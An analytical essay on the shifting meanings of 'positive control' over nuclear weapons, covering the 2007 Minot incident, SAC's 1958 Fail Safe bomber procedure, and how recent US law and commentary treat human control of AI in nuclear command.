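The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of nuclear weapons and components, and for access to them. Its handbook connects custody to positive control by requiring the custodian to secure a weapon so that positive control "is maintained at all times". In practice, somebody has to know where each weapon is and who holds it. The courier receipts serve this purpose by recording who accepted the weapon at each handover.

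Custody in this practical sense failed in August 2007, although nobody attempted an unauthorized launch. A B-52 flew from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, and the crew did not know that six cruise missiles on board carried live nuclear warheads. The missiles stayed with the Air Force, so its formal responsibility for them never lapsed. But it couldn't properly restrict access to nuclear weapons it didn't know it was moving. For that day *u* is zero, because no missile or warhead was launched, released or detonated. The episode could still have raised *u* later if someone had stolen a missile before anyone realized what it was.

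The two-person rule is a weak defence against this kind of error. If both people share the same false belief, neither will notice the error, even if both are present and properly certified. A receipt has the same weakness if its signers record what they think they are moving. It helps only if someone checks it against the actual weapon.

The 2014 manual has a stricter procedure for a closely related problem. The armed services use assemblies that look like real warheads in flight tests, and they must make sure that none of them is a real warhead. The Department of Defense requires staff, at the last practical opportunity, to inspect tamper-evident seals and serial numbers, examine markings and electrical characteristics that distinguish a test assembly from a weapon, and measure the assembly's radiation. The same checks on the missiles at Minot would very probably have exposed the mistake.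 They would also add work to every routine transfer of missiles without nuclear warheads, and a much simpler inspection might have been enough in 2007.

The newest definitions do not clearly cover a flight that carries nuclear-armed missiles by mistake. In 2014, the Department of Defense defined surety as ensuring, among other things, that there would be no nuclear weapon accidents or incidents. Its 2024 definition leaves out accidents and limits incidents to intentional acts that involve suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist activity, which excludes an honest mistake. The reworded fourth standard would cover the flight only if unknowingly removing the missiles counted as an unauthorized action that might lead to the loss of a weapon. The older requirement of "adequate security" covers it more easily, because guards who do not know that a missile carries a live nuclear warhead have no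 reason to give it the protection a nuclear weapon requires.

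## Positive control as a bomber launch procedure

Half a century before the flight from Minot, "Positive Control" was the name of one Air Force procedure. It let the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range nuclear bombers, send them toward the Soviet Union before anyone had decided to attack, because the crews would turn back unless they received a go order.

### Bombers on the ground

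The procedure grew out of a fear that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers before they could take off. *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), describes how Soviet hydrogen bombs, long-range bombers and missile development worried SAC's planners in the mid-1950s. They thought the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, would rely on surprise. They planned to keep a third of SAC's aircraft on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready to leave within 15 minutes. The alert began on 1 October 1957. SAC had 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers that year but could keep only 11% of them on alert, and it did not reach a third until 1960.

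According to Time's *Fail Safe*, the Air Force's best estimate was that its bases would get fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack. The previous standard had been two hours. Crews learned to get airborne within seven minutes of the alarm, and SAC was designing slip-on shoes so that they wouldn't lose seconds tying laces.

In March 1958, the Air Force Chief of Staff complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that faster crews were little help if nobody had the authority to send them off. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from the State Department's collection of declassified records, also records his complaints about marginal early warning and slow decisions. He proposed a concept called "Fail Safe". Before take-off, commanders would brief crews to turn back at a given point on their route unless they had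 received the "go" word. The Air Force could then launch bombers on a doubtful warning and leave the decision to attack for later.

In tests over the previous few months, the go word had reached 95% of the aircraft, and the Chief of Staff expected better equipment and procedures to bring the figure close to 100%. He was informing the Joint Chiefs rather than asking for their approval, as he had already instructed SAC's commander on 1 March to launch the alert force automatically in a "defense emergency".

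The phrase "positive assurance" occurs twice in the memorandum, and "positive" means "certain" both times. The first is assurance that the bombers would not go on to their targets without specific instructions, which means keeping *u*, the probability of use without a valid order, low. The second is assurance of having part of the retaliatory force in the air, out of reach of an attack on its bases, which serves the "always" demand.

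(An online transcription of the memorandum, U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), gives the date as 10 March 1956. That must be a copying error, because the text mentions the instruction of 1 March 1958 and the document's number is CSAFM-72-58. The Office of the Historian lists it under 10 March 1958.)

### The protest and the new name

In April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations Security Council to consider urgent measures to end flights by US aircraft carrying nuclear bombs toward its frontiers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records President Eisenhower's distress that press releases, apparently approved by the Department of Defense, had led to the protest. He telephoned Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who promised a thorough review. Christian Herter of the State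 Department did not think anyone had broken security rules. Herter then sent papers to the White House that showed the whole "Fail Safe" concept had been public since November 1957.

By 29 May the procedure had a new name. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* describes it as formerly "Fail Safe" and "now christened 'Positive Control'". Neither the memorandum nor the brief account in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III* gives a reason for the change. The timing suggests that the old name had become embarrassing, since Herter was still writing "Fail Safe" on 21 April and the term had since become associated with a Soviet accusation. Officials may also have disliked a nuclear procedure whose name began with "fail". Both explanations are guesses. The novel *Fail-Safe* cannot have prompted the change,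 because it came out in 1962.

The old name, "Fail Safe", was more informative than "Positive Control" because a reader can guess from it that a failure leads to a safe outcome. A reader can't tell from "Positive Control" what a crew does when it hears nothing.

It is unclear exactly when Eisenhower approved the procedure. At the meeting on 29 May he agreed with the Defense Department's conclusions about it, and on 1 June he approved a formal record that the Council had "noted and discussed" the department's report. By 9 July, the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958) referred to "previously approved" positive control procedures.

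In April, Eisenhower had asked whether crews could stay in the air near the point for a specified time instead of turning back at once, which would give Washington longer to send the order. The Joint Chiefs agreed that this was desirable, but the war plan already stretched each aircraft to its maximum range to cover all the targets. Without extremely favourable winds, only a small percentage of the force had enough fuel to circle and still carry out its mission.

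The answer to Eisenhower conflicts with a common description of Positive Control. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, describes the bombers as orbiting near Soviet territory until they received orders to attack or return. Most of the ground-alert force could not have done that in 1958. Orbiting would also have been a weaker safeguard, because a crew with a broken radio would not have received an order to return and would have needed another rule for what to do when fuel ran low.

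### From warning to attack or return

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an admiring account from the weeks of the Soviet protest, describes the launch sequence. It began when radar in northern Canada, in Alaska or on ships at sea picked up an unidentified object. SAC declared an alert. General Thomas Power, its commander, or a deputy then sent the order for one of scores of emergency war plans from an underground post near Omaha to any or all of some 70 bases. The crews took off toward their targets by way of a point that varied with each mission. They did not know whether they were on a test or going to war, and SAC did not permit them to arm their weapons before reaching that point.

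To go further, a crew needed a coded order. The crew had to check the order with its base, cross-check the message and radio frequency to rule out a decoy, and then receive a second order confirming the first. Normally only the president could give the attack order, which Power would relay. A group of top officials in Washington could give it if the president was unable to. Others probably had this authority too, because Eisenhower's administration began a secret programme of predelegation (Burr, 2010).

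Time predicted that SAC would recall the bombers by radio in nearly every false alarm, long before they reached the set point. If the recall never arrived, a crew without a go order would still turn back at that point. Commanders could also recall a bomber after the go order, until it released its weapon, but a crew that received no recall would then continue the attack.

| Message | Who could send it | If it did not arrive |
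|---|---|---|
| Launch order | SAC's commander or a deputy | The bombers stayed on the ground |
| Recall before the set point | Presumably SAC's commander | The bombers turned back at the point |
| Go order | The president, or top officials if the president was out of action | The bombers turned back at the point |
| Recall after the go order | Presumably whoever could order the attack | The bombers attacked |

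In September 1958 SAC also began its first test of airborne alert, called Head Start, which kept some armed bombers in the air all the time. Under the plan officers presented to Eisenhower, a B-52 would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours for a 20-hour flight and could reach Soviet targets for about 18 of those hours. The crews received frequent routine messages that needed no answer, and a different kind of message would have committed them to combat. Burr's description of orbiting bombers fits these aircraft better.

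The officers assured Eisenhower that SAC headquarters would always have the Head Start aircraft under positive control "through code and special radio". This uses the phrase more loosely, to mean a working link between headquarters and the crew, but a crew that hears nothing can turn back even when the link is dead.

Missiles could not follow the procedure, because a missile's launch commits it to the attack, while a bomber's attack is a separate act that comes hours after take-off. The Chief of Staff drew this contrast in his memorandum. He expected future warning radars to pick up false targets and did not want the United States to respond to such a warning by launching missiles it could not turn back. Burr reports that the staff who prepared papers for the National Security Council had similar doubts in 1960. They questioned whether US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable"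 missiles on warning alone, and wanted an alarm system that would report actual nuclear hits.

Engineers could in principle build a warhead that disarmed itself in flight unless it received a go signal. But the signal would have to arrive within about half an hour, and the other side would see what looked like an incoming attack. Even if every warhead disarmed itself, the launching country would have used up its missiles on a false alarm.

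### A hundred bombers

Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going on without an order. (These figures and the other probabilities in this example are invented.) The chance that all of them turn back is 0.9999^100, or about 99%, so the chance that at least one goes on is about 1%.

Now suppose the attack is real, the president orders retaliation, and each bomber has a 90% chance of receiving the go order. About 90 bombers proceed and about ten go home. That 90% is the radio's contribution to *a*, the probability of use given a valid order.

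With the same radios, SAC could have adopted the opposite rule and told crews to attack unless it recalled them. If a recall also had a 90% chance of getting through, the two rules would compare as follows.

| Rule for the crews | Average number that attack after a false alarm | Average number that attack in a real war |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back unless told to go on | 0.01 | about 90 |
| Go on unless told to turn back | about 10 | 100 |

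If bombers turn back when they receive no order, ten fewer will attack in a war, but the rule also prevents about ten attacks after a false alarm. This is a very good tradeoff, since the other ninety nuclear bombers would still be a powerful deterrent.

The 1% figure is correct only if the crews make their mistakes independently. If someone accidentally transmitted a go order and it passed every check, about 90 crews would receive it and attack. If the chance of that accident were 1 in 10,000 per false alarm, the average number of bombers attacking in error would hardly change (0.009 instead of 0.01), but about 90 would attack at once.

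The risk also adds up over many flights. The officers who briefed Eisenhower asked for about 1,000 flights with nuclear weapons in one fiscal year, roughly 190 of them practice launches of the ground-alert force. If each flight carried the invented risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one unordered attack that year would be nearly 10%.

The real risk may have been far lower, but SAC's record could not prove it. SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961, and none ended in an attack. Even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000 per flight, there would have been a 55% chance of no attack in 6,000 flights. These were also planned flights, and a crew that believed war had begun might have behaved differently.

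### "Without the slightest risk"

The Chief of Staff told the Joint Chiefs that "Fail Safe" would put bombers in the air "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the procedure foolproof. Its original name came from the engineering principle of assuming that a device will fail and arranging for its failure to do little or no harm. Time illustrates this with the dead man's throttle on a locomotive, which stops the train if the engineer dies and lets go. The bomber procedure applied the principle to a missing message and was a strong safeguard against that failure, but a false alarm could still end badly in other ways.

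One concern was that the Soviet Union might mistake the launch for an attack. At the May meeting, Quarles reported that the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction, because the Soviet Union would not recognize the launch for what it was. SAC had planned the operations carefully to avoid setting off Soviet early warning. But he admitted that each side would have some intelligence about the other's flights before the aircraft reached its radar, and that this involved "a certain risk". Eisenhower's adviser General Cutler asked Allen Dulles, the CIA director, whether they needed an intelligence estimate of the probable Soviet reaction, and Dulles said they did not.

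This was a surprisingly relaxed answer so soon after a Soviet protest about the flights. Time traced the protest to a news agency report about an imaginary flight, so it does not show that Soviet radar had seen anything. The United States denied the charge, saying that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in a scramble set off by unidentified radar signals. But the protest does show that Soviet leaders knew of the idea and considered it threatening, or at least useful as propaganda. The same article reports that the United States had sometimes sent up alert crews to be seen on Soviet radar, as in the Suez crisis of 1956. After that, Soviet commanders had some reason to treat a mass take-off as more than a precaution.

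Quarles expected the Soviet Union to take the same care not to trigger American early warning. But if both countries adopted the procedure, a false alarm in one could put its bombers in the air. The other might detect them and launch its own, and the first would then see real aircraft on its radar that seemed to confirm the false alarm. The set points would stop this only if both forces turned back before either government concluded that it was under attack.

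Losing communications mainly endangered retaliation. A bomber that missed the go order in a real war would fly home, perhaps to a base that had been destroyed. The tests that reached 95% of aircraft took place in peacetime, with SAC's headquarters intact. Power liked to say that without communications all he commanded was his desk. From February 1961, SAC kept an airborne command post flying continuously in case an attack destroyed the one near Omaha. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975) that the effort to build the communications for controlling the alert force brought "endless problems and failures". A radio failure could also be disastrous after a mistaken go order, because the crews would miss the recall.

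The crews were another source of risk because the procedure relied on their obedience. Burr cites the memoir of Major Don Clawson, an Air Force pilot, who denied that the B-52 had any electronic interlock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. A crew could also have flown past the set point through a navigational error, but it would still have had to arm and release a weapon to cause a nuclear attack.

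The July briefing was more reassuring about accidental release. To release a weapon from a typical bomber, a crew member had to pull out a locking pin by hand, and someone had to operate the release controls, which SAC kept sealed or switched off in peacetime. The officers therefore told Eisenhower that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation "approaches zero". Like the sensors in a warhead, these steps guard against accidents but not against a crew that means to attack.

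Launching armed bombers also risked a crash. Until 1958 the Air Force had never flown with complete, war-ready weapons, and two B-52s had accidents at or near Loring that summer. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to confine the Head Start test to that base, so that any radioactive material scattered by a crash would be limited to one place. Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month after the test began. B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris both times, and the programme then ended. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion or followed a false alarm. But they show that the phrase "the slightest risk" was too strong, because a scramble on a false alarm would have put far more armed aircraft in the air at once.

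### The argument over *Fail-Safe*

Novelists took up the danger of a wrong order. In Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), a deranged general starts a nuclear attack on Russia. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's *Fail-Safe* (1962), SAC bombers receive attack orders by accident, which starts a crisis. The novel made the procedure's old name, "fail-safe", famous four years after officials had dropped it. Its premise also shows the procedure's weakest point, which is that having crews turn back when they receive no order offers no protection once a crew has an order it believes.

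The Air Force made a film in reply, *SAC Command Post*, during 1963 and 1964. According to Burr, it presents positive control as a safeguard and explains that crew members had to authenticate any attack order and act together before they could drop a bomb. A disturbed pilot therefore could not start a war alone, which is a fair answer to part of the public's fear. But the film omits predelegation and the crews' ability to act without orders.

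The Air Force never used the film publicly. Burr suspects that a film about SAC's readiness for war no longer suited President Johnson, who wanted calmer relations with Moscow, but he has found no document that settles the matter. The film would not have fully answered Burdick and Wheeler, because it was meant to show that nobody could trigger a war through an unauthorized launch, and the crisis in *Fail-Safe* starts with an accident in sending orders.

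## Where the three meanings disagree

In *Fail-Safe*, an attack order goes out by accident, and the bomber crews follow procedure when they act on it. Under the preventive meaning, this is a loss of control because the bombers attack without a decision by anyone in authority. Under the assured-use meaning, the crews are not at fault because they carried out the order they received. This meaning doesn't address the accidental order itself, since it concerns only valid orders.

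### What each meaning covers

Under the assured-use meaning, a government has positive control if crews will use the weapons when it gives a valid order. That outcome depends on many people and machines, which the government can test only in peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. Hayes quotes the remark but sides with Ashton Carter, who argued in 1987 that connectivity changes from moment to moment during a nuclear attack, as links fail, some recover, and generators run out of fuel. If Carter is right, *a*, the probability of use given a valid order, is at best an average over situations that nobody has observed.

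The preventive meaning covers acts and objects, such as a technician's work on a warhead or a set of codes in a safe. An inspector can check many of these on an ordinary day. The bomber-procedure meaning covers only aircraft between take-off and weapon release.

The word "positive" also describes different things. In assured use, it describes the government's confidence, and in the surety rules, it describes deliberate measures. Its meaning in the bomber procedure is less clear because the 1958 records don't explain the name. "Positive" could refer to the affirmative go order, without which the crews turned back. It could also mean "certain", as it did in the Air Force Chief of Staff's memorandum that March.

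The meanings differ most over what should happen when no message arrives. Under the preventive meaning, nothing should change, and a locked weapon stays locked. The Department of Defense explains in its handbook that US missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Under the assured-use meaning, silence is a disaster if somebody has given an order and harmless otherwise, but a crew can't tell which from silence alone. Bombers on the way to a target are burning fuel and can't wait indefinitely, so the procedure has to specify what their crews should do if no message arrives.

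The three meanings also differ on what counts as a loss of control. Assured use fails when a valid order has no effect, and it can also fail when the response is late. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's measure counts only crews who complete every step within the weapon system's time limit. The preventive meaning has a lower threshold, because an opportunity to tamper is enough, but the loss may be reversible. The Department of Defense tells its security forces to deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, to regain control of the weapon immediately. The bomber procedure fails only if an aircraft goes on to attack without a valid order.

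### Five events

The table applies each meaning to five events. "Silent" marks cases where a meaning contains no standard that the event could meet or break. In the third row, the crews believe the forged order and act on it.

| Event | Assured use | Prevention | Bomber procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid order never arrives | Loss of control | No loss | No loss |
| One person is alone with launch codes | Silent | Loss of control | Silent |
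| A forged order passes authentication | Silent | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Bombers take off on a false alarm and return | Silent | No loss | No loss |
| A leader gives a valid order because of a false warning | No loss | No loss | No loss |

**A valid order never arrives.** This is the standard failure of assured use. Under the preventive meaning, nothing has gone wrong, because nobody has touched a weapon without authority. Bomber crews who do not receive the go order follow procedure by turning back. They would break the rule by flying on in the hope that an order existed.

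**One person is alone with launch codes.** US rules require two people for positive control material, which includes the codes, so under the preventive meaning, positive control is lost even if the person never opens the envelope. The U.S. Air Force wrote its two-person rule for weapons so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This reasoning applies to the people who look after weapons and codes, but not to the president, whom the Department of Defense calls the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons.

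There is still positive control in the sense of assured use, because a valid order would get through. It would be lost if the lone custodian destroyed the codes. The bomber procedure does not apply yet, because it governs what crews do in the air. It would apply only if the custodian used the codes to send a go order, which is the next event.

**A forged order passes authentication.** The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction counts any intentional launch or release without approval from proper command authority as "deliberate unauthorized use". The crew launches intentionally, although in good faith, and the forger supplies the malice. The bomber procedure also fails, because its cross-checks were there to catch decoy messages. (Someone who reduced the procedure to the rule about silence would have to call it silent here, since the crews did receive a message.)

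Assured use sets no standard for forged orders. Negative control, which is usually paired with it, does set one, and negative control has failed. Crews who act fast and ask no further questions make assured use more likely, but they can also make the forgery more effective, because they will respond to a forger in the same way.

**Bombers take off on a false alarm and return.** The procedure was designed for this case. Under the preventive meaning, positive control is not lost either, partly because of how the 2024 instruction defines its terms. "Launching" means sending a nuclear-armed missile into flight, and "releasing" means separating a weapon from an aircraft so that it can be used. A bomber that takes off and lands with its bombs aboard has not launched or released anything in these senses. Control could still be lost under this meaning if a crew armed a weapon on the way or if an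 aircraft crashed.

Assured use does not apply here because there was no order to carry out. The flight could still affect *a* for a while afterwards. The returning bombers would need fuel and rested crews, so fewer of them might be ready if a real order came that evening.

**A leader gives a valid order because of a false warning.** This is not a loss of control under any of the three meanings, although it could kill more people than any other event in the table. It is also realistic. Burr recounts how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to call the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he heard that other warning systems showed no attack. (Burr dates this to 1980 but blames an exercise tape, which matches the false alarm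 of November 1979, so he may have merged two incidents.) If Carter had ordered retaliation, the order would have been valid under all three meanings, and the crews would have been right to obey it.

The bomber procedure would help in practice, because leaders would have hours to recall the aircraft. But if nobody discovers in time that the warning was false, the bombers attack on a valid order and the procedure has worked as designed. Anyone worried about false warnings therefore has to state that concern separately, whichever meaning of "positive control" they prefer.

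None of the five events is a loss under both assured use and prevention. The theft of a missile would be, because the thieves would have it without authority and the president could not use it.

### The case for a common core

Despite these differences, all three meanings might express one idea, that nothing happens without an affirmative act by someone in authority. "Positive" would then have an ordinary English sense. This reading fits the bombers' go order and the surety standard on deliberate launches. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* dates the development of the standards to 1960, two years after the bomber procedure received its name, so a shared way of thinking is at least plausible.

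But "nothing happens" is too broad. Strategic Air Command's commander could send the bombers up before the president had decided anything. In a fire, a warhead's weaklinks fail without anyone ordering it, and the Department of Defense wants its safety requirements to hold "with or without human intervention". It is more accurate to say that nobody *uses* a nuclear weapon unless someone in authority has acted to order it. The preventive meaning and the bomber procedure both fit this description, although preventing theft involves more than that.

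Assured use does not pass, because it is the converse of the common core. The common core is the claim that crews use a weapon only if someone has ordered it, while assured use is the claim that crews will use the weapon if someone orders it. An arsenal that can never fire satisfies the common core, because *u*, the probability of use without a valid order, is 0, but it does not satisfy assured use.

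An example from Hayes shows the gap on a smaller scale. Suppose that a crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, and that the missile and warhead then have a 0.90 chance of working. The chance that the order produces the intended detonation is 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.765. Someone in authority has performed the affirmative act in every case, and almost a quarter of the time it achieves nothing. (Hayes complains that Strategic Command measures both probabilities but leaves the first out of its estimate that a warhead will reach its target.)

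The common core omits assured use. It could be extended to say that crews use nuclear weapons when, and only when, someone in authority orders it. But this restates the always/never dilemma without acknowledging that the two demands conflict, so it would not help an engineer decide whether to use a lock that lowers both *u* and *a*.

### Whether the bomber procedure bridges the gap

A better reply is that the bomber procedure called "Positive Control" seems to meet both demands, because an early launch saves the aircraft from destruction and the return rule restrains them. The Chief of Staff presented it this way, claiming in a memorandum reproduced by the Office of the Historian that the concept would "materially improve our deterrent posture". On this view, the procedure already includes assured use.

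This is right about the purpose of the procedure as a whole. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 60 of 100 bombers on the ground (an invented figure) and the other 40 would all receive their orders. If all 100 take off in time and the go order reaches 95% of them, as in the Air Force's tests, 95 attack instead of 40, which is a large gain in *a*.

But the gain comes from the early launch, which also adds some risk of an attack that nobody ordered. The return rule limits that risk, but it also keeps five bombers out of an ordered attack. The Chief of Staff's wording reflects this loss. He promised that "the entire force" would turn back without authority, but only that "a large portion" would receive the go order.

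The trade-off between the two demands therefore remains, and a bomber that misses a genuine go order is still a failure of assured use.

### Three questions for identifying the meaning

A reader who meets "positive control" without a definition can usually identify the meaning by asking three questions:

1. What is its opposite?
2. What would count as its failure?
3. What should happen if no message arrives?

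Hayes describes positive control in the sense of assured use, as the assurance "that nuclear weapons always can be used". Hayes also mentions its counterpart, negative control. Positive control in this sense fails if a crew never receives a valid order or doesn't act on it, so silence is a failure if the missing message was a valid order.

The Department of Defense uses the preventive meaning in its handbook when it writes that a custodian "must secure the weapon to ensure positive control is maintained at all times". Positive control in this sense fails if the weapon is unguarded, missing, stolen, or otherwise held by the wrong person. If no message arrives, the custodian keeps guarding the weapon.

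The third example comes from the National Security Council meeting of May 1958. The record published by the Office of the Historian mentions "the launching of our SAC forces under the Positive Control concept". The opposite of positive control here might be a launch that commits the bombers to attack, and a failure would be an attack without a go order. The phrase alone leaves open what crews do if they receive no order. A note to the same record describes crews without orders as "promptly returning to their bases", which identifies the bomber procedure.

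That last answer is worth looking up in the original records, because a later description can mislead. The State Department's summary of the same documents, also from the Office of the Historian, refers to "procedures to recall them before attack if the alarm proved to be false". A reader might conclude that the bombers would attack unless someone called them back.

The questions don't always have a single answer. In the handbook chapter that contains the sentence about custodians, the Department of Defense also says that US weapons must be "safe, secure, and under positive control". It explains this phrase as a whole to mean that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never otherwise. A failure could be a dud or an unauthorized explosion, and "positive control" might mean preventing either or both. It is therefore safer to apply the questions to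 each sentence than to a whole document. The department's announcement of the 2024 instruction repeats the phrase without the explanation, so the questions can't be answered there.

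## What writers on AI and nuclear weapons mean by "positive" control

The same questions help with writing on AI, where "positive" usually comes with the word "human". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, examine how automation could affect the risk of nuclear war. They explain the always/never dilemma and cite Sagan's conclusion that nobody can fully meet both demands. In the next paragraph they argue that nuclear weapons are so destructive that officials will be cautious about automating them, and that a strong bias towards "maintaining positive human control over nuclear weapons" should therefore limit the risks.

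A reader who has just learned about the "always" demand could think "positive control" refers to it. The sentence would then mean that officials who care most about getting launch orders carried out will be the most careful about automation. But the rest of the paper suggests that these officials would have a reason to automate more. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate, and they think it could help ensure that "launch orders are faithfully executed", which Steinbruner would have called positive control.

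Shortly before using the phrase "positive human control", Horowitz and colleagues write that one way to cope with the risks of automation is to keep people "in the loop", which they explain as "requiring positive human input". The phrase therefore very probably means that a system cannot take a given step on its own but must wait for a person to act. Horowitz and colleagues contrast this with keeping people "on the loop", where they only supervise. In that case the system goes ahead if the supervisors do nothing, much as bombers under a rule of "attack unless recalled" would have.

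This use, which means keeping a human in the loop, is close to the preventive meaning but not the same. When an officer fires a missile without orders, a human is in the loop, but prevention has failed. A coded lock stops a thief without needing a human in the loop.

The person in the loop may also contribute very little. In 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Both times, the operators made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's judgement to a machine.

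They also doubt that every country shares the bias towards human control, citing a Soviet system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether the Soviet Union ever put it into service. In the version they describe, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and no order to halt came within a set time (somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour), it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers could then fire rockets to transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

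On this account, Perimeter had a human in the loop because an officer took the final step. But that officer gained the authority to launch if headquarters went silent, whereas the American bombers turned back if they heard nothing. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines automated nuclear use more narrowly, as use by a system that "once turned on" could launch weapons "without further human intervention". The word "further" is needed because somebody still has to turn the system on.

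### "Positive human actions" in US law

A closely related phrase appears in American law, in the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy. President Biden signed this one on 23 December 2024 (Arms Control Today, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*).

In the first part of the section, a "sense of Congress" (an expression of opinion), Congress welcomes AI in early warning, communications and planning but urges care that it doesn't expose strategic weapons to new risks. The second part declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: AI might affect how weapons function, affect how people validate messages from command authorities, or erode the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution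 of decisions by the President" about the use of nuclear weapons.

"Positive" again describes an affirmative act by a person. This differs from the assured-use meaning, because Congress lists the principle among safeguards and failing to deliver a valid order to a crew would not violate it.

The acts Congress had in mind are harder to identify. Shanahan lists five functions of nuclear command in US doctrine: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Decision-making covers assessment and consultation about whether to use the weapons, and force direction covers carrying out what the president decides. "Execution of decisions" sounds like force direction. On that reading, people must act to carry out the order, such as by sending the message or turning launch keys, and Congress assumed that the president would already have made the decision.

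It is better to read "execution of decisions" narrowly, as carrying them out, than loosely, as making them. On the loose reading, "human" would add almost nothing, because the president is already human. But the narrow reading leaves a gap. The principle would not apply to a launch that no president had ordered, because that launch would not be the execution of a president's decision. The general words about nuclear safeguards would have to cover that case.

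Three of five published summaries of the section shift the human's role from the execution to the decision. The five summaries come from the news site Nextgov (*FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities*, 2024); Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the provision (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*); the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group (*FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*); AI Frontiers (*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*); and the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI laws.

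| Summary by | What section 1638 protects, in that summary | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | Positive human action in executing the president's decisions | Execution |
| Encode | Human control of "final authorization" | Decision |
| AI Frontiers | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Decision |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | The principle of human decision-making | Decision |
| Center for AI Policy | "Meaningful human control" of nuclear weapons | Not specified |

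The shifts from execution to decision occur in published work, whereas the examples used elsewhere to separate the meanings are invented. Someone who read only Encode's summary could conclude that software may carry out a launch once a person has authorized it, which Congress advised against in the enacted text. Encode worked with the armed services committees of both chambers, so its account is some evidence of what the drafters wanted. It is weaker evidence of what Congress enacted, because the enacted sentence does not mention authorization. The Center for AI Policy quotes that sentence right after its paraphrase, so its readers can compare the two.

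Section 1638 is also a weak instrument. It says what AI "should not" do, gives no penalty and makes no official responsible.

Congress does not seem to have amended section 1638 since. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the notable nuclear provisions of the fiscal year 2026 act and mentions no change to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* does describe a change to another of the 2025 act's AI provisions, section 1532 on high-performance computing. An overview of notable provisions could miss a small amendment, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

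A stronger rule than section 1638 may follow. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Section 1638 presupposes that decision and addresses its execution. If both were in force, separate provisions would cover the decision and its execution, and the provision on the decision would be stricter.

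Neither text bars AI from choosing targets. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, treats the "selection of targets" and the "execution of the launch or detonation" as distinct uses of AI. It classifies both as high-consequence uses, which need a senior official's written approval before deployment. Liang adds that Gillibrand also proposed a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out.

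The committee's text is not yet law. The House passed its own version in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act.

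### Biden, Xi and the decision to use nuclear weapons

When Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the importance of human control over the *decision* to use nuclear weapons, according to Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nextgov treats this affirmation as the same policy as section 1638, although the two barely overlap when taken literally.

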